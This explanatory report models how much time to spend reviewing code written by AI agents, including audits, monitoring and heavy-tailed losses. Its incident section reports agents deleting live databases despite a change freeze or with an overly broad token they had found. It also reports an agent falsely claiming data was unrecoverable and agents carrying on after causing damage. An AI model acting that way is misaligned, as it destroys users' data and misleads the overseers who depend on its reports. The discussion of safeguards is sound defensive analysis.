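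### Auditing people's understanding

Sampling can also test whether people still understand the code that agents write for them. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of work, which may span hundreds of commits across many pull requests. They would then question the people responsible, at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

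For each important aspect of the work, somebody has to be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its main decisions, though no single person has to know everything. If nobody can, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone can. Repeated failures lead to stronger measures, such as rolling back earlier releases. A failed audit doesn't count against anyone in a performance review, so people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

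Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure, assuming that failures are independent.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

The calculation is the same as for a clean sample of code. With 17 audits a quarter, a company would almost certainly notice if people had stopped understanding a quarter of their work. But a single failure wouldn't prove that the problem was that widespread. If only 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would still find at least one failure 58% of the time. Failures probably cluster within teams, so auditors would learn more by spreading audits across the organisation.

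Nobody has yet tried the method in practice. If two auditors and two developers attend each 90-minute meeting, 17 meetings take about 100 person-hours, plus the auditors' preparation time. That may be reasonable for a large AI company, but it would be a heavy burden for a small software team. Bodkin and colleagues leave adapting the method to ordinary software development for future research. A small team could start by asking one developer a week to explain a randomly chosen change to a colleague.

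To see whether human attention was already declining, they also examined public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. They separately analysed 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests (PRs) in a quarter. Among other accounts, another person reviewed about 80% of PRs without detectable AI use in both periods. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for PRs with AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For fleet operators, the share reviewed by another person fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when the comparison included only projects that were active throughout.

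Human comments fell more sharply than review rates. The baseline is early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use. By June 2026, reviewers outside the fleet accounts were writing 36% as many comments per line as reviewers had at baseline on PRs with AI use, and 46% as many on PRs without detectable AI use. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

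Bodkin and colleagues read the drop in comments as a sign of reduced attention, though AI reviewers or more routine code in longer PRs could also be the cause. Asking developers to explain a random sample of their merged work would directly test whether they understand it.

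## How delay in finding errors changes the answer

When a team reviews only a sample of its changes, defects in the unreviewed changes remain until someone finds them. The cost formula uses an average of 600 minutes for each escaped defect, whether it is found after an hour or a year. But the damage from some errors depends almost entirely on how long they go undetected. For those errors, a prompt check after the merge can help nearly as much as a review before it.

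### How the cost of an error grows

Some errors do all their damage at once. If an agent's script deletes customer records that have no backup, finding the error sooner won't bring them back. Other errors do damage at a steady rate. A function that adds the wrong tax produces more bad invoices every day, and somebody has to correct each one. Errors in shared code do damage at an increasing rate, because people and agents write more code that depends on it. If a shared function returns times in the wrong time zone, a new report may use it next week and a billing rule the week after.

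The table shows invented figures for the minutes of work that one error of each kind causes. The wrong tax causes 120 minutes of work a day. The work caused by the shared function starts near zero and rises by 4 minutes a day each day.

| Error | Found after 1 day | 10 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong tax on invoices | 120 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 10,800 |
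| Faulty shared function | 2 | 200 | 1,800 | 16,200 |

Only a check before the script runs can save the records. A check of the shared function can wait a few days, but not three months.

For the tax error, the answer depends on how much damage it does each day. Suppose the example team did its 20-minute reviews one day after each merge instead of before it. Reviewers would catch a defect in 7.4% of changes, each after an extra day of damage. If a defect does 120 minutes of damage a day, the delay adds an average of 8.9 minutes per change. At 10 minutes of damage a day, it adds only 0.7 minutes, which may be less than the time lost by making every change wait for a reviewer.

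When damage accelerates, estimating the average damage from the average delay gives too low a figure. If one faulty shared function goes undetected for 10 days and another for 90, the average delay is 50 days. A 50-day delay would cause 5,000 minutes of damage, but the two errors cause 8,200 on average.

### Whether late repairs take longer

Many software engineers believe that an error takes many times more work to fix late in a project than early, with ratios of 100 to 1 or higher in some accounts. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. The book used data from the 1970s, when programmers still worked with punch cards. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM later reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 for large projects, but they didn't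 publish the underlying data.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 47,376 defect records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The median coding error took 10 minutes to find and fix during code review and 16 minutes during acceptance testing, when users try the product. The slowest tenth of coding errors took at least 35 minutes in code review and at least 60 in acceptance testing. The increase was steepest for requirements errors, the slowest tenth of which took at least 42 minutes in an early review and at least 126 in system testing. Most of the differences between phases were not statistically significant.

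The study is good evidence against a universal law, but it has no data from after release, when escaped defects start to affect customers. The median project lasted only 61 days, which gave few errors time to become deeply embedded. All the teams also used the same disciplined development method, which aims to remove errors early.

The study measured only repair work, but the escape cost L also includes damage. If a late repair took 1.6 times as long as an early one and the defect did no other harm, L would be 48 minutes and the break-even error rate q* would be 83%. Reviewing the example team's changes would then waste time, because their error rate is only 10%. At that rate, even the first minute of reading is worthwhile only if L is above 180 minutes, six times as long as an early repair.

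A team should therefore estimate L from the work of tracing faults, the harm to customers and the code it would have to rewrite, not by applying a rule-of-thumb multiplier to the repair cost. Agents may keep the cost of the repair itself low. In the sample that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, 70% of the confirmed repairs were opened by the same agent that wrote the faulty PR.

### How long defects stay hidden

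Some defects stay hidden for years. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Bugs went undiscovered for 2.1 years on average, and the oldest for 20.7 years. The median was 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* Bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network used inside vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, perhaps because fewer people run that code.

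The kernel figures depend on developers naming the commit that introduced each bug, and LWN, a Linux news site, warns that developers sometimes name the wrong commit or none at all. The data also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true delays are probably longer.

Security flaws often last even longer, since a flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated that flaws lasted an average of four years across 11 open-source projects, from about two in the browser Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. It found no significant reduction in the lifetime of memory flaws after projects adopted fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input to make it fail.

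GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives a similar figure of 218 weeks before disclosure, but notes that its method probably overstates the delay. Once people knew about a flaw, they typically released a fix within 4.4 weeks, so nearly all the delay came before discovery.

Reviewing every change before it is merged wouldn't necessarily catch these vulnerabilities. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* examined 3,663 of them and found that creating one took at least four commits on average, so a reviewer who reads one of those commits sees only part of the problem.

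Studies have so far followed agent-written code for only a short time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week, for both agents' and people's pull requests. But if agents' bugs stay hidden as long as kernel bugs do, a 30-day study would miss more than half of them.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers a longer period. It tracked 464,900 issues that code-checking tools had flagged in AI-written commits, and 22.7% were still in the code at the end. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. This suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all, although the older issues came from earlier AI tools and may differ in other ways. About nine in ten of the issues made code harder to maintain without breaking it, so the figures are weak evidence about serious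 defects.

Even an obvious failure can stay hidden while nobody runs the code. In one case from that study, the agent Devin added code with an undefined variable to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, so one of the tool's functions crashed whenever someone ran it. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

### How often to audit

A team can shorten these delays by searching regularly for faults that are already in use, for instance by comparing recent invoices with the accounts. Suppose new faults start at a rate of r per day, each costs h per day until someone finds it, and one audit costs A. If the team audits every T days, it spends A/T per day on audits. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two audits and so lasts T/2 days. The total is

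cost per day = A/T + r × h × T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2A/(r × h))

If an audit takes 600 minutes, a fault starts every 60 days and each fault wastes 120 minutes a day until it is found, the best interval between audits is about 24 days. The team then loses 49 minutes a day, half to audits and half to faults. Auditing twice as often or half as often raises the loss by only 25%, so a rough estimate of h is good enough. Even if the true h is four times the estimate, the team audits only half as often as it should.

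The idea comes from factories and military equipment. In 1956, Acheson Duncan showed how a factory could choose the size and timing of its samples to maximise its income. In 1963, Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan worked out the best times to inspect a machine whose failures stay hidden until someone checks it. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter that builds on their work, gives standby generators and stored missiles as examples. It derives the square-root formula as an approximation and notes that shops can use it to decide how often to reorder stock.

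The chapter also gives exact solutions for a machine that can have only one fault at a time. With the example's numbers, an interval of 23 days minimizes the cost up to the first discovery, and an interval of 29 days minimizes the long-run cost per day. The square-root answer lies between them.

Auditors can also miss faults. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves this problem exactly. In a simpler estimate, if each audit has an independent 74% chance of finding a fault, the average delay rises from 0.5 to 0.85 audit intervals, and the team should audit every 19 days. More frequent audits won't help if auditors can't recognise the fault at all.

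The fault rate may also change, such as when agents start using a new model. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* covers this case. The best audit frequency rises with the square root of the fault rate, so if faults become four times as common, the team should audit twice as often, which means every 12 days.

Missing an audit adds more to the total cost when faults get worse at an increasing rate. If every fault behaved like the shared function in the table, the best interval between audits would be 30 days. Waiting 60 days would raise the total cost by two-thirds, compared with a quarter for faults that do steady damage.

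### Repeated and one-off faults

An agent with a misleading instruction may make the same mistake in many changes. If reviewers read a random fraction f of changes and notice the mistake with probability s, each instance has a chance of f × s of giving it away. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, show that the average number of inspections needed to catch a lasting fault is one divided by the chance of catching it each time. For a repeated mistake in code, the average number of instances up to the first catch is therefore

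1/(f × s)

With f = 10% and s = 74%, reviewers take an average of about 14 instances to catch the mistake. They catch it within nine instances about half the time, but one time in twenty they need more than 39. The average delay is two weeks if the mistake appears once a day and over a year if it appears once a month.

By contrast, the same sample catches a one-off fault 7.4% of the time, and no later instance will reveal a fault it misses. Hall, Young and colleagues make this distinction for computer chips in *A Quality-Cost Model of In-line inspections for excursion detection and reduction*. A scratch may affect a single wafer, while a faulty machine damages every wafer until someone stops it. They add that some isolated faults are early signs of a lasting problem, so a team should look for a cause before treating any defect as a one-off.

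Repeated faults are an exception to Deming's rule that a factory should test everything or nothing, because catching one defect prevents later ones from the same fault. Suppose all of the example team's defects came from repeated faults, a new fault started every two months, and only reviewers noticed them. Reviewing a fraction f of the 1,000 monthly changes for 20 minutes each takes 20,000 × f minutes. If s is the chance that a reviewer spots the fault in a change they read, each fault escapes an average of 1/(f × s) − 1 times before it is caught, and each escape takes up 600 minutes. The total time is lowest when reviewers read about 14% of changes, at 90 hours a month compared with 335 for full review. If the defects were all one-offs at a 10% error rate, full review would take less total time than reviewing any sample.

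The saving depends on the team correcting the agent's instruction as well as the change a reviewer happened to read, because otherwise the agent can repeat the mistake. Tracing earlier instances of the mistake also shortens the delay in finding those that review missed.

### Noticing that the error rate has changed

A control chart can show when an agent has started making more mistakes. Walter Shewhart developed the method at Bell Labs in the 1920s. The team plots the share of sampled changes in which reviewers find a defect, and looks for a cause when the share rises above

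p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

Here p is the usual share of reviewed changes in which reviewers find a defect, and n is the number of changes in each sample. In the example team, a tenth of changes have defects and reviewers find 74% of them, so p is 7.4%. If the team reviews 100 changes a month, the limit is 15.3%, so the team investigates when reviewers find 16 or more defects in a month.

With such a small sample, the chart is slow to reveal a change. If the error rate doubled to 20%, the chart would have about a 40% chance of showing it each month, and the team would take about two and a half months on average to notice. If the team reviewed all 1,000 changes, it would almost certainly notice in the first month. Lowering the chart's limit would also speed up detection, but it would cause more false alarms. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from one sample to the next, is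 better at detecting a modest but lasting rise.

The chart assumes that the sampled changes are independent and that reviewers keep the same standards. If reviewers get tired and miss more defects, the line falls and the agents appear to have improved.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of its users, perhaps 1%, and compares its failures with the old version's. If nothing looks wrong, the team extends the release to 10% of users and then to everyone. Monitoring software can automatically return users to the old version when failures pass a set limit. A fault that would do 120 minutes of damage a day across all users does about one minute a day at the 1% stage.

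A small first stage can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 and the first stage has 1,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will encounter it. A longer stage helps only if people use the new code during that time, so a stage that runs in March won't reveal a fault in the code for year-end accounts.

Monitoring catches crashes, slow pages or a drop in completed payments, but a less visible fault, such as a misdated invoice, needs its own check. A rollback doesn't undo damage already done, and it may fail if the new version has changed how the system stores its data.

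Suppose these tools catch 60% of the example team's escaped defects quickly enough to cut the time lost to each from 600 minutes to 60. The average loss per escaped defect falls to 276 minutes and q* rises to 6.1%, so the best review time drops from 20 minutes to about 7. The total falls from 38 minutes per change to 25. With no review it would be 28, so reading every change now saves only about 2 minutes per change, not counting the monitoring itself.

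About 93% of the remaining benefit of review comes from defects that monitoring doesn't catch quickly. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on wrong results, security flaws and possible data loss than on errors that would quickly crash the program.

Monitoring and rollback can replace review for changes whose faults would be visible, do little harm before they are fixed, and be easy to undo. A new page layout may meet all three conditions. If every escaped defect wasted 60 minutes, q* would be 50%, and few agents make errors that often. Faults in a change to the tax calculation would not be visible on their own, but a daily comparison of invoices with an independent calculation could reveal them. A script that deletes records is not easy to undo, so someone should check it before it runs, however good the alarms are.

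## Rare and very costly failures

In the running example, an escaped defect causes an average loss of 600 minutes. This average is a good guide if most defects cause a loss close to it. But if one defect in several hundred destroys a customer database, it can cause a larger loss than all the others together, and the team may not have had one yet. The best amount of review time then depends on losses that don't appear in the team's records.

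### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but make up much of the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto first used for incomes. If b is the smallest loss, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (b/x)^a

The tail index a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above 10,000 minutes are 32 times rarer than losses above 1,000 minutes if a is 1.5, but only five times rarer if a is 0.7.

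When a is above 1, the average loss is a × b/(a − 1), and the largest losses, making up a share p of all losses, carry this share of the total:

p^(1 − 1/a)

The largest 1% of losses therefore account for 10% of the total at an index of 2, 22% at 1.5 and 66% at 1.1. Under an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, they would account for about 6%.

When the index a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless something caps the losses. If a is 0.7, losses between 10,000 and 100,000 minutes are a fifth as common as losses between 1,000 and 10,000 minutes but ten times larger, so they add twice as much to the average. Each further tenfold range adds twice as much as the one before it, so the total grows without limit.

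Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend models with an infinite average loss on the grounds that they often fit the data better than models with a finite average. Real losses are finite, since there is only so much money in the world. An analyst can cap the losses in the model to reflect this, but the results may then depend on the cap.

### How heavy real tails are

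The Hill estimator is a common way to measure the index. It takes the k largest losses, averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the smallest of them, and inverts the result. Its standard error is roughly a/√k, so with 20 large losses the error is about 22% of the index. Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of the data, so a team would need records of 400 to 2,000 escaped defects to get 20 large losses. At 26 escapes a month, the example team would need between 15 months and more than six years to collect them.

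Banks have better records of their operational losses, which come from failed processes, systems and people, including fraud. Chen and Wang cite a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli that found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly. Chen and Wang also cite work by Eling and colleagues that puts the index for losses from cyber incidents between 0.6 and 0.7.

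*Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in a breach. The index was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. With an index this low, the total number of people affected grows faster than the number of breaches, because the largest breach is likely to be bigger in a longer record. Doubling the number of breaches multiplies the total by about 2.7.

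Other researchers doubt that the tail is a pure power law. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined hacking breaches since 2014 and found that capped Pareto and lognormal distributions fit equally well. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so the average is always finite. The two distributions can look alike over the range of past breaches but give very different probabilities of a breach larger than any so far.

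The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of cost. If cost grew only with the square root of the number of records, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for cost, and the average cost would be finite.

Differences in terminology can mislead too. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a "tail index" of 0.81 for complaints about cyber crime, but it uses the term for the inverse of *a*, so its result corresponds to an *a* of about 1.24. That value implies a finite average.

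There is less evidence on software faults. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found heavy tails in the financial losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020, and errors in configuring or implementing IT systems were among the categories with the highest average loss. Severity ratings for outages depend on who reports them. The *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that companies that run web services rate most of their failures as low severity, while users' reports indicate medium severity. Longer outages tend to be more severe in the users' data but not in the operators' data.

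Insurers fill such gaps with assumptions. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) modelled cloud interruptions with three distributions that had the same average length but different tails. The expected loss was 5,770 euros with the heaviest tail and 6,180 with the lightest, because the heaviest-tailed distribution also included many very short interruptions. So a heavy tail doesn't raise the expected loss if the average length stays the same. But a heavy tail makes the average hard for a software team to estimate.

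### When coding agents cause the damage

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

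A similar failure hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. Leib (2026) reports founder Jeremy Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted the business for about 30 hours.

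Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, published its own report, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. The command also made the customer's backups appear to be gone. Railway had separate offsite backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

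Some victims do not recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

It can be hard to tell how much an agent is to blame for a failure. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its Kiro coding agent make changes. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that it has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

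Amazon's retail website had several outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor before someone removed the reference. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the outages, and that in one, an engineer followed bad advice an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. Both accounts of the December event are compatible with the agent making a bad decision and the access controls allowing the agent to act on it.

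Larger collections of cases show what kinds of damage occur, but not how often. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 user-filed issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. People are more likely to report a serious failure than a trivial one, so the true share of serious failures is probably lower. The ratings also don't measure how large the worst losses are, because the top category includes $2,400 in wasted cloud fees, while a lost company database might cost a thousand times more.

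*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the report showed whether the user could undo the harm, it was easy to undo in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29% and was at least partly permanent in 40%. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which lists 487 events involving AI agents of all kinds, separates real harm from attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, as anyone estimating a loss distribution must.

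People have caused far worse failures than any of these agent failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix put the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. At $100 an hour, that would pay for more than three billion minutes of an engineer's time.

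### The running example with a heavy tail

Suppose the example team's losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.7, start at 60 minutes and can't exceed 1 million minutes, or about $1.7 million. The index comes from the studies of breaches and cyber losses, so it is a cautious assumption and not a measurement of code defects. With B as the cap, the average is

average loss = a/(1 − a) × b^a × (B^(1 − a) − b^(1 − a))/(1 − (b/B)^a)

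This gives an average loss of about 2,450 minutes per escaped defect, four times the original 600. Yet half of all escaped defects cause a loss of less than 162 minutes, and only 7% exceed the average. Just over half of the expected loss comes from the one defect in 225 that causes a loss of more than 100,000 minutes.

If serious defects are as easy to find as minor ones, the review-time rule depends only on the average loss per defect. The best review time rises from 20 to 42 minutes per change, and reading takes about 700 hours a month instead of 330. A team that kept using 600 minutes in the rule would review too little and lose 27 minutes per change.

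Nobody knows the right cap, but it matters less than one might expect.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss | Best review time | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minutes | 1,160 minutes | 30 minutes | 13 | 48 minutes |
| 1 million minutes | 2,450 minutes | 42 minutes | 6 | 60 minutes |
| 10 million minutes | 5,020 minutes | 53 minutes | 3 | 71 minutes |
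| 100 million minutes | 10,160 minutes | 63 minutes | 1.5 | 81 minutes |

Raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles the average loss (10^0.3 ≈ 2) but adds only about 11 minutes of review, because the best review time grows with the logarithm of the average loss. When the average loss doubles, the team can offset it by halving the escapes, which takes 15 × ln 2, or 10.4, more minutes however long the review already was. Even with a cap as high as the CrowdStrike loss, the average loss would be about 29,000 minutes and the best review time would be 79 minutes.

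### Severe faults that are hard to find

Serious defects may be harder to find than minor ones. A command that deletes the wrong volume can look like ordinary clean-up code, and a reviewer may need to know how the live system is set up to see the danger. It helps to treat such defects separately from minor ones.

In this example, ordinary defects still waste 600 minutes each, and one change in 10,000 also contains a severe fault that wastes 1 million minutes. Without review, severe faults waste an average of 100 minutes per change, compared with 60 for ordinary defects. If a severe fault takes 15 minutes to find, like any other, severe faults alone justify 15 × ln(100/15), or 28 minutes of review per change. Including ordinary defects raises the best review time to 35 minutes.

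If a severe fault takes 120 minutes to find on average, the first minute of reading saves 100/120, or 0.83, minutes of expected loss, which is less than the minute it takes. Reviewing for these faults alone isn't worth the time, even though they cause most of the expected loss.

However, the same reading also finds ordinary defects, so severe faults still justify a somewhat longer review. The table assumes that each minute of reading counts towards finding both ordinary defects and severe faults. Its last row adds a safeguard, such as a reliable backup, that limits the damage from a severe fault to 10,000 minutes. The totals leave out the time spent on the safeguard.

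| Policy | Severe faults that escape review | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 160 minutes |
| 20-minute review | 85% | 123 minutes |
| 35-minute review | 75% | 118 minutes |
| 60-minute review | 61% | 125 minutes |
| 20-minute review and a safeguard | 85% | 39 minutes |

The best review length is again about 35 minutes, but the extra 15 minutes save less than 5 minutes per change, and three-quarters of the severe faults still get through review. The safeguard saves 79 minutes per change compared with the best review alone, so the team could spend up to 1,300 hours a month on it and still save time overall.

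That figure depends on an invented rate of one severe fault in 10,000 changes. If such faults were 100 times rarer, the safeguard would save only about 14 hours a month. That might still justify maintaining a backup system, but not an elaborate programme of controls.

### Limiting the damage

Better limits on the agents' access could have saved the databases at Replit and PocketOS. More careful code review wouldn't have, because the agents deleted the databases while working, before there was a finished change to review. The PocketOS agent needed a token that worked only in the test environment, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's design made it easy to create one with far more access than the work required. Replit's separation of databases removes the same danger for its users.

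Backups and delayed deletion let the mistake happen but make it reversible. A backup is a much weaker safeguard if the agent can delete it too. PocketOS recovered because Railway kept another copy elsewhere. But even an imperfect safeguard helps a great deal. If the example team's backup failed one time in ten, the total would be 47 minutes per change, compared with 118 for the best review alone.

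Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that applies the same idea to an agent's work on a computer. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until a person accepts them, and shows the agent what each command did. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still in the separate area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

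YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer, so it couldn't have restored a volume on Railway's servers. It might have stopped the agent from reading the token, since it can ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file. Asking first matters because some harm, such as leaking a password, can't be undone. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Backups also help little when an error puts wrong data into every copy before anyone notices.

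Damage limits and review can partly replace each other. In the heavy-tailed version of the example, suppose safeguards cap each loss at 10,000 minutes. The average loss then falls from 2,450 minutes to about 780, and the best review time falls from 42 minutes to 24. The team saves nearly 18 minutes per change, or about 290 hours a month, before paying for the safeguards.

### Why past averages mislead

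A team normally estimates its escape cost by averaging its past losses. When losses have a heavy tail, that average is usually too low. If the example team reads each change for 42 minutes, about 74 defects escape in a year. There is a 72% chance that none of them causes a loss of more than 100,000 minutes. In such a year, the expected average loss is about 1,160 minutes per escaped defect, less than half the true figure. Using that average, the team would conclude that 30 minutes of review per change is enough.

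In a year with one of the larger losses, the average would jump to around 5,000 minutes, and the team would probably start to read too much. So a single year's average is likely to be well below or well above the true value. More data improves the estimate only slowly, and it wouldn't help at all if losses had no cap and an index of 1 or less. Chen and Wang point out that the sample average would then grow without limit as losses accumulated.

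A team can also have no recorded incidents and still be at risk of a serious one. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off the approval step for each command because it slowed their agents down. While debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and didn't record a security incident. But the agents also had the access to delete important tables, and no independent check would have stopped them.

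A team can learn more about its largest possible loss from near misses like these than from its average past loss. It can also work out the worst command each agent could run with its current access, and how long recovery would take. It can't learn this from random review, because ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 changes takes about 30,000 clean reviews.

### Limiting the worst losses

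Minimising expected cost makes sense for a company that can absorb its worst loss, but a small company might not survive its first severe fault. A firm with 100 teams like the one in the example would have eight or nine severe faults escape review every month and could budget for them.

Banks and insurers therefore also measure the tail directly. The 99% value at risk is the loss that 99% of cases don't exceed. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The cap affects these two measures very differently for one escaped defect in the heavy-tailed example.

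| Largest possible loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million minutes | 37,000 minutes | 162,000 minutes |
| 10 million minutes | 42,000 minutes | 416,000 minutes |

Value at risk is easier to estimate than expected shortfall, and Chen and Wang note that it stays finite even when the average loss is infinite. But it doesn't reflect how bad the worst 1% can get. Expected shortfall does, so uncertainty about the cap makes it uncertain too. Without a cap, expected shortfall is infinite whenever the average loss is.

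The percentage used for value at risk can also determine whether a team accounts for a danger. With 20-minute reviews, a hard-to-find severe fault escapes in about 8% of months. A team that limits its monthly value at risk would ignore these faults at the 90% level but treat them as its main problem at 95%. To bring the chance below 5% by reading alone, the team would have to spend 80 minutes on every change, which is full-time work for eight people.

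Under a stricter policy, the company sets a limit on the chance of a loss it couldn't survive, and minimises its costs within that limit. Suppose a severe fault would bankrupt the example team's company if it got past review. Over five years, the team's agents make 60,000 changes, about six of which contain a severe fault. With 20-minute reviews, at least one of these faults is almost certain to get past review. Cutting the chance of bankruptcy to 1% through review alone would take almost 13 hours of reading per change.

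With 20-minute reviews and a backup, the company could meet the same limit if the backup failed no more than once in 500 severe faults. Two safeguards that each failed one time in 22 would work about as well if they failed independently. PocketOS's ordinary backups wouldn't have counted as a second safeguard because the command that deleted the data also made them unavailable.

Companies can also share the risk, but this works poorly for losses with the heaviest tails. When losses are ordinary, ten companies that each take a tenth of one another's losses all have steadier losses. Chen and Wang describe a proof that for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less and no cap, sharing makes each company more likely to exceed any given loss. This is because each company is exposed to all ten companies' catastrophes. A cap on losses weakens this result, so insurance can still help when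 the insurer is large compared with the worst case.

### Weitzman's argument and its critics

If losses had no cap and an index of 1 or less, the expected loss would be infinite, and under the review-time rule the team would have to read each change forever. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

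Weitzman started from the fact that people have limited data on how widely the possible outcomes vary. Even if the outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, nobody knows its exact width, and averaging over all the plausible widths produces a curve with a heavy tail. He also made the standard economic assumption that the harm from losing a little more consumption grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, the expected harm from a catastrophe is infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has today to make the future slightly safer.

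He called this the "dismal theorem" and didn't take the infinity literally. Any real analysis has to assume some limit on the harm. The recommended policy may then depend mainly on that limit, which nobody knows how to set, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can look more precise than it is.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about people's preferences. The same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and many other unlikely disasters, but people don't behave as if a tiny chance of catastrophe were infinitely bad. Societies can also learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. Robert Pindyck added the same year that if the harm has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending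 as a heavy-tailed one.

The St. Petersburg paradox is an older example of the same difficulty. A lottery pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected payout is infinite, but Chen and Wang observe that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

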